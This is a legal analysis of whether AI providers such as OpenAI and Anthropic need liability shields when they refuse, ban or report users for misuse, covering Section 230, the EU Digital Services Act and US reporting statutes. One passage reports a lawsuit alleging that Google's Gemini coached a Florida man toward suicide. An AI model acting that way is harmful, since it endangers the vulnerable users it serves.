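# Safe harbors for AI providers that act against misuse

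## What AI providers do against misuse, and who can sue them for it

AI providers are companies that run AI systems and give the public access to them. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some users try to do harm with these systems. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. A protective action is a step that a provider takes to stop or limit misuse. These actions range in severity from declining to answer a question to reporting the user to the police.

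A provider faces legal risk whether or not it takes each of these steps. A user it bans or reports by mistake may sue, and so may the victim of a user it left alone. A safe harbor, or shield, is a rule that protects a party from some legal claims if the party meets stated conditions. People disagree about whether AI providers should have one for acting against misuse.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possible claims. Martin runs a small bookkeeping firm and uses a chatbot for his clients' accounts. For three weeks, he also tells it what he would like to do to the supervisor who fired him from his last job, and which door the man leaves by and when. Software flags the messages, which could be a plan, passing anger or notes for a crime novel. The provider can ignore them, close Martin's account or call the police.

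### The protective actions, from mildest to gravest

The mildest step is for the model to refuse to answer or to leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help that could enable violence, while still letting people discuss violence as news or history. A provider can also filter requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that runs one classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on every request before the model receives it, and a second on the request and answer together before the answer goes out. If Martin asks where his old supervisor parks and gets no answer, he loses very little.

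Interruption goes further and ends the conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to do this automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or the idea of seriously hurting someone. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several interruptions (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Some AI systems work as agents, which carry out tasks themselves, for example by sending emails, running code or making bookings. Blocking an agent's action means stopping one of those steps before it takes effect.

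Suspension removes access temporarily, while account closure removes it permanently. When OpenAI closes an account for violence, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company sometimes puts a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, which also affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

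Providers also close accounts on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Not all of the bans were for misuse, since Anthropic also bans people who sign up from countries it does not serve.

A provider can then warn other companies about a user. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists two industry bodies among the company's partners: the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up to work on safety, and the Tech Coalition, which works against child sexual abuse online. Membership in such a body does not show that a company passes on the names of people like Martin. If a company did pass on his name, several services might shut him out based on one reviewer's reading.

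The most serious step is a referral, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't break the figure down by country or say how many arrests or charges followed, so it doesn't show how often a referral was right. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and criticizes the company for not publishing a threshold for either.

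In one Florida case, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to a *USA Today* story that 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) relayed in Chinese. The police had both the chat logs and screenshots the woman had kept of his messages to her.

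A Brazilian case is less clear. Rijo, citing a news site that cites the BBC, describes a farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days, accusing him of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without the chatbot's replies. The file in the Florida case also lacked the chatbot's replies.

### From flag to decision

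Most cases start with automated detection. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognizes copies of known files by their digital fingerprints. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* notes that the company also uses reports from users and outsiders. A flag at this stage means only that a message resembles something the company wants to review.

OpenAI says trained staff then assess the flagged conversation alongside the surrounding exchange and the user's behavior over time. In Martin's case, a reviewer might find chapter headings earlier in the conversation. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules and ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

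OpenAI has firmed up its commitment to call the police but loosened the criteria for doing so. In 2025, in a passage that Futurism quoted, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Under the April 2026 policy, OpenAI does tell the police when what a user writes points to an "imminent and credible risk" that other people will be harmed. The policy adds that the criteria are flexible, because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing. Martin has named a target and a time but hasn't mentioned a weapon, so under the 2026 wording a reviewer could defend either calling the police or not calling them.

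Anthropic's process looks similar from the outside. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in which the company's monitoring software flagged a Florida woman's conversations and an employee read them. The company judged that she posed a credible threat to a sheriff's office and told the local police. Prosecutors charged the woman, who the sheriff said had used Claude like a diary, with making a written threat.

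It is less clear how often a human reviews a case that ends in something milder than a referral to the authorities. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues sketch, repeated suspicious requests lead to warnings, suspensions and bans, and a human reviews a case only before the provider reports it. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average roughly 63,000 a day, so software probably decides most of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, and OpenAI says it "may" notify users of the reasons for its decision. At Anthropic, a little over one in ten appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026. An appeal can get Martin his account back, but it helps him much less once police officers have come to his door.

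### What a person can claim when the provider acted

A wrongful-action claim is a claim by someone harmed because the provider acted. The table lists who might bring one after a mistake, and on what grounds.

| Protective action | Who a mistake may harm | Likeliest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A user with a lawful need for the answer | Breach of contract; discrimination |
| Interruption | A user cut off in the middle of work or in distress | Breach of contract; negligence |
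| Blocking an agent's action | The user, and customers waiting for the result | Breach of contract; interference with business; negligence |
| Suspension | The user, and colleagues on the same organization's account | Breach of contract; interference with business; discrimination |
| Account closure | The same people, for longer, with stored work at risk | Breach of contract; interference with business; discrimination |
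| Warning other companies | A user whom other services now turn away | Defamation; breach of privacy; interference with business |
| Referral to the police | The user, or someone the police take for the user | Defamation; breach of privacy; negligence |

These claims differ considerably in strength. This paragraph describes the general pattern in US law, though details vary by state. For breach of contract, Martin would argue that he paid for a service and the provider withdrew it without cause. Terms of service usually reserve a right to suspend users who break the rules, so the dispute would be over whether he broke them, and the sum at stake may be little more than his subscription fee. If he missed a client's tax deadline because of the ban, he might add a claim for interference with business. He would generally have to prove that the provider knew of his relationship with the client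 and meant to disrupt it, and a company trying to stop a threat will rarely have intended that disruption.

For a discrimination claim, Martin would instead have to link his treatment to a trait that civil rights law protects, such as race or religion. For instance, he could show that the filter flags angry messages in one community's language far more often than the same messages in English. Some statutes also require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a classifier flagged the messages.

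Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. A warning to other companies or a referral can therefore defame Martin, but a ban that only he knows about cannot. If the provider forwards his messages word for word, he would have to challenge what it added, such as the label "credible threat", or what it left out. The missing chatbot replies in the Brazilian case could therefore matter in a civil suit as well as a criminal one. A privacy claim works even if everything in the report is true, because the user is objecting to the disclosure of private messages. Providers usually answer that the user agreed to such disclosure in the privacy policy.

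People who have no contract with the provider are left with a claim for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. When OpenAI's referral practice became public, Futurism asked how the company would guard against swatting, in which a hoaxer makes threats in someone else's name so that armed police raid that person's home. If a hoaxer had written the messages in Martin's name, the real Martin might never have opened the chatbot or accepted its terms.

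### What a victim can claim when the provider did not act

Suppose instead that the provider ignores the flag and Martin attacks his old supervisor. The supervisor would bring a failure-to-act claim, again usually for negligence. A duty to act would be hard to establish, because courts in common-law countries do not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The supervisor would need an exception, such as a duty to warn, which is a legal duty to alert a threatened person or the police to a known danger. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, describes the rules on what AI companies owe their users and the public as deeply unclear.

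Real complaints tend to mix this claim with another. Lior describes a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025 after long exchanges with the company's chatbot, Gemini. According to the suit, Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it, which is a failure to act. The suit also claims that Gemini coached him toward his death. This second claim is about the product's own output and does not depend on Google having flagged anything.

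### Three shields

A legislature could protect providers against any of these claims, and people who argue about "a safe harbor for AI" often mean different protections. A safe harbor for acting against misuse would protect the provider when Martin sues over the closed account or the police visit. One for failing to act would apply when the supervisor sues because nobody called, and one for the model's own harmful output would apply if the chatbot had helped Martin plan the attack. Section 230, the US statute that protects websites in disputes over their users' posts, comes up in arguments about all three.

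The subject here is the shield for acting, but the shield for failing to act keeps entering the debate because one decision can be both an act and an omission. Suppose the provider closes Martin's account but does not call the police, and the attack follows. If the supervisor sues, the provider can answer that it closed the account in good faith and that the law shields protective actions. Whether that defense succeeds depends on how the statute describes the claims it bars. A shield limited to claims "by the user" would not stop the supervisor, but one that covers "any claim arising from" the closure might. In a real case, the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account beforehand and reportedly had not told the police.

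If the law protects the provider from liability when it reports Martin but not when it doesn't, calling the police becomes the financially safer choice in every doubtful case. If the law protects it either way, it has no financial reason to read the messages carefully.

### Immunity, defense, presumption and good faith

Shields also differ in strength. An immunity bars the claim itself, so a judge can usually dismiss Martin's suit at the start, before the provider has to hand over any internal records. With a defense, the suit goes ahead, and the provider must raise the protection and prove that it meets the conditions, often after months of exchanging evidence. That costs the provider more, but it gives Martin a chance to learn what the reviewer looked at.

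A rebuttable presumption is a starting assumption in one side's favor that the other side can overturn with evidence. A court might begin by assuming that the provider had proper grounds to close the account, and Martin could then show that the reviewer never opened the rest of the conversation. He would need the review log to show this, so being allowed to rebut the presumption helps him little without access to the provider's records.

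Many legal protections depend on good faith, an honest belief in a proper reason for acting. Laws differ on whether the belief must also be reasonable. A reviewer who sincerely mistakes a crime novel for a murder plan meets the honesty requirement, even if they read carelessly. If the belief must also be reasonable, the reviewer's failure to read the chapter headings counts against the company. Providers already use similar language for emergencies. OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2026) allows disclosure without legal process on a "good faith belief" that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, and Anthropic makes an exception if it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death.

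Honest belief is an awkward test for a ban that software imposed, because nobody may have held any belief about Martin. A court would have to look at what the people who built and tuned the filter believed, unless the statute protected only bans that a human had reviewed.

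## What existing moderation immunities cover

Since 1996, US law has protected online services that remove objectionable material. The protection grew out of a libel suit against Prodigy, an early online service whose bulletin boards had a screening program and "Board Leaders" who deleted posts that broke its guidelines. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued over allegedly libelous statements that someone had posted about it. In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written the words itself, while a distributor such as a newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991, a federal court had treated CompuServe as a distributor because it exercised no editorial control over the forum at issue. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher because deleting posts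 was a form of editorial control. Services that moderated posts therefore faced greater liability than services that didn't.

Representative Christopher Cox called the ruling "backward", and he and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, the conference report on the bill named the overruling of *Stratton Oakmont* as one of its specific purposes. Under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking, the statute sets out three protections:

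- Subsection (c)(1), the publisher clause, forbids courts to treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- Subsection (c)(2)(A), the blocking clause, protects "any action" by which a service, acting voluntarily and in good faith, limits access to what it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable".
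- Subsection (c)(2)(B), the tools clause, protects a service that gives other people the technical means to restrict such material.

The blocking clause is the closest thing US law has to a general safe harbor for protective actions, so its exact wording matters.

### The blocking clause, word by word

The clause covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", which roughly means anyone who gives multiple users access to a server. Courts have applied the term to Google, Facebook, Amazon, broadband companies and public libraries. In a privacy case against Zoom, a trial court refused to limit the term to services open to the public. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers and serve millions of people, so they very likely qualify. A developer whose model people download and run on their own machines would have a harder time qualifying.

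"Voluntarily" excludes steps that a court or statute compels. In April 2026, for example, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend sued, saying he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had suspended the account voluntarily, but once the order was in force, its defense to a suit by the man would be the order, and the company would hardly need Section 230.

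The good-faith requirement is the main difficulty. The trial-court rulings collected by the Congressional Research Service are not entirely consistent. One judge held that a provider "must actually believe that the material is objectionable for the reasons it gives", so a pretext defeats the defense. Another thought that ignoring a user's repeated requests for an explanation could show bad faith. But judges have also held that a mere mistake doesn't prove bad faith, and one suggested that selective enforcement doesn't either. The Republican National Committee sued Google, citing a study in which Gmail sent Republican campaign emails to spam far more often than Democratic ones. The committee lost, partly because the study gave no evidence of Google's motive. In most of these rulings, judges looked at whether the provider was honest and paid little attention to whether it was careful, so the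 reviewer who sincerely mistakes Martin's crime novel for a murder plan would probably meet the requirement.

Whether a provider acted honestly is a question of fact, though, and a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss usually has only the complaint to go on. In *Thompson v. The Meet Group* (2026), a livestreamer alleged that the service had disabled his account and stolen $10,000 from him. The company invoked the blocking clause, but a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply it at that stage because the complaint didn't show what he had posted or why the company had acted. The alleged theft might also have ruled out good faith. The law professor Eric Goldman was puzzled that the company had chosen this defense (Goldman (2026), in *Section 230’s Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More*).

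The action must also "restrict access to or availability of" material. A social network can easily meet this requirement, for example by deleting a post. The clause does not mention users, accounts, payments or the police, so a provider whose action involves any of these must connect it to some material.

Read broadly, "otherwise objectionable" could make the rest of the list redundant. Some courts do read it broadly because the statute covers material the provider "considers" objectionable, and they have applied it to spam and malware. A New York appeals court applied it to vaccine misinformation. Other courts have read the phrase more narrowly, in light of the adjectives that come before it. A California trial court denied YouTube protection for removing a video because somebody had allegedly inflated its view count, reasoning that Congress had potentially offensive material in mind.

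Threats, harassment and instructions for violence fit both the narrow and broad readings, while code for a cyberattack probably fits only the broad one. Anthropic's bans on users in countries it doesn't serve may fit neither, because they don't clearly restrict any objectionable material.

### Filters, rivals and the tools clause

The leading cases on the limits of "objectionable" come from security software. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), Kaspersky's program blocked Zango's software, and Zango sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Kaspersky under the tools clause, which contains no good-faith requirement. Zango had waived any argument that the clause implied one. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about "covert, anticompetitive blocking". Without some limit, he wrote, immunity might reach conduct that Congress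 "very likely did not intend to immunize". For more than ten years, no court found a security company open to liability on that theory, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*.

Enigma Software sued its competitor Malwarebytes for flagging its programs as "potentially unwanted", alleging that Malwarebytes did so to take its customers. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit majority held that the phrase "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230 does not cover software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma's allegations were therefore enough for the suit to proceed. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute is broadly worded and contains no such exception. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Justice Clarence Thomas similarly criticized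 the majority for relying on purpose and policy rather than the text.

Enigma won that point, but after two more years of litigation the trial court dismissed the case on the merits, as Goldman (2021) had predicted in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*. The Ninth Circuit revived part of the case in 2023. The exception for rivals therefore kept Malwarebytes in court for years, regardless of whether Enigma's claims had merit.

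AI providers' terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers they receive. A provider that bans a rival under that rule may have a good contract argument, but *Enigma* would make it hard to argue in the Ninth Circuit that the rival's activity is "objectionable".

The tools clause can protect companies that give others the means to restrict material, such as a firm that sells a classifier for catching requests about weapons or offers parents a way to block topics. It may also cover some warnings between companies. A New Jersey court applied the clause to a service that investigated internet addresses and passed on what it found, because this helped others to restrict spam. A shared list of digital fingerprints for known abuse images looks similar. A message telling other providers that a particular user is dangerous is a much weaker candidate, because it identifies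 a person but not the material to restrict.

### Why most account-closure suits fail on other grounds

The livestreamer in *Thompson* still lost, because the terms of service reserved the company's right to terminate accounts and waived damages, and the court found that he had no property interest in the account. Services win most such suits with little help from the blocking clause.

One reason is that the publisher clause is easier to use, because a service that relies on it doesn't have to show good faith or explain what it found objectionable. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have treated withdrawing content as a publisher's decision, just like printing it. Justice Thomas has argued that the text supports applying the publisher clause only to what a service leaves up and the blocking clause to what it takes down. He has a point, because if the publisher clause covers removals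 regardless of motive, the good-faith condition that Congress wrote into the other clause rarely matters. Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff's own posts are information from "another" provider, as the publisher clause requires.

Courts have recently ruled mostly for the services. In *Tate v. Meta* (April 2026), the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate sued after Instagram closed six of their accounts, and a federal judge in California held that the publisher clause barred the suit, including the contract claim (discussed in Goldman, *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*). In March, a California appeals court reached the same result in a suit by a business whose ads Google had suspended, and said that the reason for the refusal did not matter. In *Nordheim v. LinkedIn* (2025), the plaintiff sued LinkedIn both for suspending him and for leaving up another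 user's accusations, and lost on both claims.

In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a user alleged that an AI system had picked his account for suspension, and the court still held that Section 230 barred his claims (summarized by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). The publisher clause does not require good faith, so a court applying it to an automated ban does not have to decide what the software's makers believed about the user or whether a classifier can meet that standard.

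The best count of these suits is *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals and the Benefits of Internet Services* (Goldman and Miers, 2021), which collected 62 US cases through March 15, 2021, in which users sued a service for closing their accounts or removing their content. It excludes suits by people who had no contract with the service, such as website owners unhappy with their search rankings. Services won every case that reached a final outcome, and about 90% ended on a motion to dismiss or at a similarly early stage. Yet Section 230 succeeded in fewer than half of the cases, even counting those in which it defeated only some of the claims. Services also relied on their terms of service and on the First Amendment, including the rule that it restrains governments, not private companies.

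Goldman and Miers built their sample from legal-database alerts, citations and tips from blog readers, and they acknowledge that it can't support statistically reliable conclusions. It omits cases that settled before a court reached the substance. More than half of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, compared with about a quarter in federal civil cases generally. That surely helped the defendants, although plaintiffs with lawyers fared no better. Miers was working at Google when the study appeared, and she and Goldman argue openly in it against laws that would force services to carry content. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain why the services won every case. Social networks did not need new legal protection from lawsuits by banned users in 2021, and the 2025 and 2026 rulings give little sign that they need it now.

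Much of the protection that contract terms give online services extends to AI providers, because a termination clause works the same way whether the product is a message board or a chatbot. But the clause can't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a swatting victim. It can also fail if the web page doesn't display the terms clearly. In a 2025 suit against the travel site Viator, a federal court in California held that the terms weren't conspicuous enough to bind a customer, according to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*.

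### When a service breaks its own promise

A service can lose its protection through promises about its own screening. Care.com, which matches families with caregivers, advertised that it ran background checks. The parents of an injured baby sued over those statements, and in December 2025 an Illinois appeals court let the case proceed. The court reasoned that the company's duty came from its statements about its own screening, and that keeping those promises did not require it to moderate anyone else's posts.

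Courts find it harder to decide whether Section 230 applies when the promise concerns moderation itself. The *Tate* court applied it to an alleged promise of advance notice and an appeal. But on the same day, another judge in the same federal district decided *Ligon v. Meta*, a suit by a political candidate whose ads and accounts Facebook had removed. That court held that sending notices and hearing appeals are not publishing activities, so Section 230 did not bar claims about them. Goldman sides with *Tate* because the duty to notify would arise only once the service had decided not to publish. Ligon still lost because his claims had no merit, and the Tates' lawyer couldn't find any promise of an appeal in Meta's documents during an hour of argument.

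AI providers have a slightly perverse incentive to promise users less in order to limit their legal risk. OpenAI says it "may" tell users why it acted against them. If it said "will" and then closed an account without explanation, the user would have a claim that some courts would hear despite Section 230.

### A defense that now comes with a longer wait

Section 230's main practical attraction has been that it can end lawsuits early, and the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) weakened that advantage. The ruling came in litigation over thousands of suits that accuse social media companies of addicting and harming young people. Meta had asked the trial court to dismiss several claims on Section 230 grounds, lost in part and appealed immediately. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in August 2026. It held that Section 230 provides a defense to liability,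 not immunity from suit, so a company that loses an early motion must ordinarily wait for a final judgment before it can appeal.

A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, and the judges in *Tate* and *Ligon* could still have ruled as they did. The services harmed are those that were entitled to dismissal but were wrongly denied it. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services without Meta's money will take down lawful speech to avoid such legal fights. In suits over removals, the same uncertainty instead gives a service a reason to leave content up.

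State courts may narrow the protection further. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) says a ruling by Massachusetts's top court in the state's suit against Meta severely limits, or perhaps eliminates, Section 230 there.

### Closing Martin's account

No court appears to have published a ruling yet in a suit by a user whom an AI provider banned. The social media cases, which are the obvious precedents, fit less well than they seem to.

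Suppose a provider cuts off Martin, a bookkeeper, and he sues for breach of contract. The provider cites *Tate* and the publisher clause. But *Tate* concerned Instagram, where users post publicly, and the court described Meta's conduct as deciding "whether to exclude material that third parties seek to post online". Martin was only exchanging private messages with a chatbot. A judge might extend the publisher clause to private messages, or might conclude that a company isn't acting as a publisher when it shuts off a bookkeeper's software. If the judge took the second view, AI providers would depend on the blocking clause much more than social networks do, and they would have to meet its good-faith condition.

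The blocking clause covers the ban fairly well. Martin's messages about the supervisor count as violent or harassing on any reading, and closing the account stops him from writing more of them or getting answers. His best reply is that the closure also cut off his access to his clients' ledgers, which nobody found objectionable. The provider would cite the words "any action" and say it had no practical way to block only the threats. That argument is stronger if the provider tried something milder first.

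### Refusing to answer, and material the service writes itself

If a model has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, the instructions never exist, so it is odd to say that the refusal restricts access to them. A filter that blocks a finished answer before it reaches the user fits the statute's wording much better, because the material already exists. Users will see little difference between these designs, but the statute may treat them differently. The financial stakes of this distinction are probably small.

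It is unclear whether the blocking clause protects a company that restricts material its own system produced. The argument for coverage rests on the text. Congress limited the publisher clause to information from "another information content provider" but left those words out of the blocking clause, which refers only to "material". The statute also lists among its policies the removal of disincentives to blocking and filtering technologies, and stopping a model from sending out a recipe for nerve gas is consistent with that policy.

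However, the conference report described services that courts had treated as publishers of "content that is not their own", and a Good Samaritan ordinarily helps with a danger that someone else created. A broad reading could also protect bad products. If a clumsy filter deleted a warning about a lethal drug combination from a chatbot's answer and the user died, the company might defend itself in court by claiming that it had restricted, in good faith, material it considered objectionable. Congress probably did not want to block that suit.

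The debate about AI and Section 230 concerns the publisher clause and bears only indirectly on action against misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out both positions. Some commentators say that an AI program composes its own output, which makes the company a creator of the content, especially when the output includes a claim absent from the training data. Others compare chatbots to search engines and autocomplete, which courts have protected, because a chatbot answers only when prompted and draws on text written by other people. One group of scholars places AI products on a spectrum between retrieval and creation. Courts have lately become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in generative AI cases, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).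 If that trend holds, companies will lose the publisher clause's protection for what their chatbots write, and the wording of the blocking clause will matter more.

The text alone favors protecting an output filter, but the drug example shows why a court might still resist that reading. A judge could distinguish the two situations by who is suing. A user who sues because he couldn't get the nerve gas recipe is challenging the restriction, while the family of a user who died because the answer was incomplete is challenging the answer the company sent.

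### Blocking an agent's purchase

Suppose Martin asks an AI agent to buy a tracking device, and the provider stops the order. The provider has blocked a transaction, which is not obviously "material". The provider could argue that the seller's listing is the material and that stopping the order makes the listing less available. That argument is weak if Martin can still open the page and buy the device himself.

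The publisher clause offers little help either. In September 2025, a federal court in California held that processing payments is not publishing, even when it supports a publishing business. The case concerned claims that Apple and other app store owners had processed illegal payments for casino-style games. A judge in New Orleans used similar reasoning about bookings on Airbnb. Both courts were deciding whether a platform could escape a legal duty, and neither was considering AI agents. But if handling a payment isn't publishing, then refusing to handle one probably isn't either. As AI systems take more actions instead of only producing text, the 1996 law will cover less of their conduct.

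### Why a police report falls outside the text

The blocking clause protects action to restrict access to material, whereas a referral gives Martin's messages to someone who did not have them before. If the provider closes his account and also calls the police, the clause can protect the closure, but the call is a separate act with its own consequences. Even if the provider argued that both were part of a single effort to stop him, a court would have to ignore the clause's wording to cover the call.

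The publisher clause also fails, because it protects a service from liability for what other people say, and a provider that calls Martin a "credible threat" is speaking for itself. A 2025 case from Rhode Island suggests that even a go-between may not be protected. Tip411 passes anonymous tips from citizens to the police. A man sued the company behind it for negligent design, saying that someone had used it to send false tips about him, which led officers to confront him aggressively. The court refused to apply Section 230. Goldman considers this clearly wrong, because the statute protects services that merely carry other people's words. Even if he is right, his argument would not help a company that picks out the messages, assesses the risk and contacts the police on its own initiative.

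Section 230 also leaves the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws intact. Its publisher and blocking clauses therefore do not bar a user's claim that a provider broke those laws by disclosing the user's messages. Providers that report users need another source of protection, which separate reporting statutes supply in certain cases.

### The European Union preserves an exemption and adds duties

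The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, deals with the *Stratton Oakmont* problem more modestly. A hosting service is not liable for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly on finding out. Some services feared that searching for illegal content would make them look too active to qualify for this exemption. Under Article 7, a service does not lose the exemption "solely because" it investigates voluntarily, "in good faith and in a diligent manner". The investigation must therefore be careful as well as honest, so a reviewer who never opened the rest of Martin's conversation could satisfy many American judges and still fall short in Europe.

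Article 7 preserves a defense against people harmed by a user's content, so it gives a service partial protection from liability for failing to act. It gives the service no defense against a user it removed. If Martin lived in Lyon and sued over his closed account, Article 7 would be irrelevant. Searching also remains risky, because a service that investigates may find illegal content, and once it knows about that content, it has to act or lose the exemption for it.

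The EU's Digital Services Act gives banned users procedural rights. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account because of information the user provided must give a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and the law or contract term it applied. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide those complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users of those platforms take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Small companies are exempt from these platform duties. Under Article 54, users can seek compensation for losses they suffer because a service broke its obligations under the Act.

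In the US, a company that promises to give reasons or hear appeals may face a claim it could have avoided by promising nothing. The DSA removes the advantage of making no promise by requiring covered services to do both.

It is less certain how much of this applies to AI services. The DSA covers intermediaries, mainly companies that carry, store or help people search for information, and doesn't mention chatbots. A chatbot provider that saves a user's prompts and files arguably hosts them, in which case Martin could demand reasons for the ban. The chatbot's answers are harder to classify because the user didn't supply them. Article 20's complaint procedure covers only platforms that spread users' content to the public, which an ordinary private chat doesn't do. A feature for publishing chats or sharing custom bots might qualify.

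Coverage is clearest where AI is part of a service that the European Commission has already designated as very large, meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The list includes Google Search and Bing, which both show AI-written answers, and X, whose deployment of the chatbot Grok the Commission began investigating in January 2026. After OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, the Commission began to assess whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Designation would oblige OpenAI to assess and reduce the broader risks of the service. It would not by itself entitle Martin to reasons or an appeal, because Articles 17 and 20 apply to hosts and platforms.

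## Reporting laws, with and without immunity for the reporter

Section 230 doesn't cover reports to the police, so any protection must come from reporting laws, which vary widely. US law gives banks almost complete immunity when they report a customer. EU law requires hosting services to report suspected threats to someone's life, but the article that imposes this duty offers no protection if the service is wrong. The Canadian government's proposed *Bill C-34* (2026) would have a regulator publish guidance on when chatbot companies should call the police.

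| Law | What triggers a report | Required or allowed | Protection for the reporter | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception (US) | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | Allowed | Complete defense | Lack of good faith |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A and 2258B, child abuse material (US) | Actual knowledge of an apparent violation | Required; allowed if the violation is only planned or imminent | Immunity from civil claims and criminal charges | Intentional misconduct, actual malice, recklessness about physical injury, or an unrelated purpose |
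| 31 U.S.C. 5318(g), bank reports (US) | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect a crime, usually from $5,000 | Required; voluntary reports also protected | Immunity from private suits | Nothing in the text; courts disagree about good faith |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (US) | A cybersecurity purpose | Allowed | Immunity, with prompt dismissal | Sharing outside the Act's rules |
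| Mandatory reporting act, child abuse material (Canada, 2011) | A tip about a web address, or reasonable grounds to believe one's own service was used for an offense | Required | Immunity from civil suits | Lack of good faith |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (EU) | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Required | None in the article | Not applicable |
| Bill C-34 (Canada, not yet law) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm | Recommended, in guidelines still to come | None | Not applicable |

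### The emergency exception

In the US, Martin's case would probably depend on the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law from 1986. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the Act generally forbids online services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' communications, and that users can sue over forbidden disclosures. Under an exception in section 2702(b)(8), a company may give messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

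The exception was narrower when Congress first wrote it in 2001. The company had to believe "reasonably" that the danger was "immediate". Congress removed both words a year later, and the current wording protects an honest but careless reviewer better. Under section 2707(e), good-faith reliance on a statutory authorization is also a "complete defense" to suits under the Act "or any other law", which on its face includes defamation and negligence.

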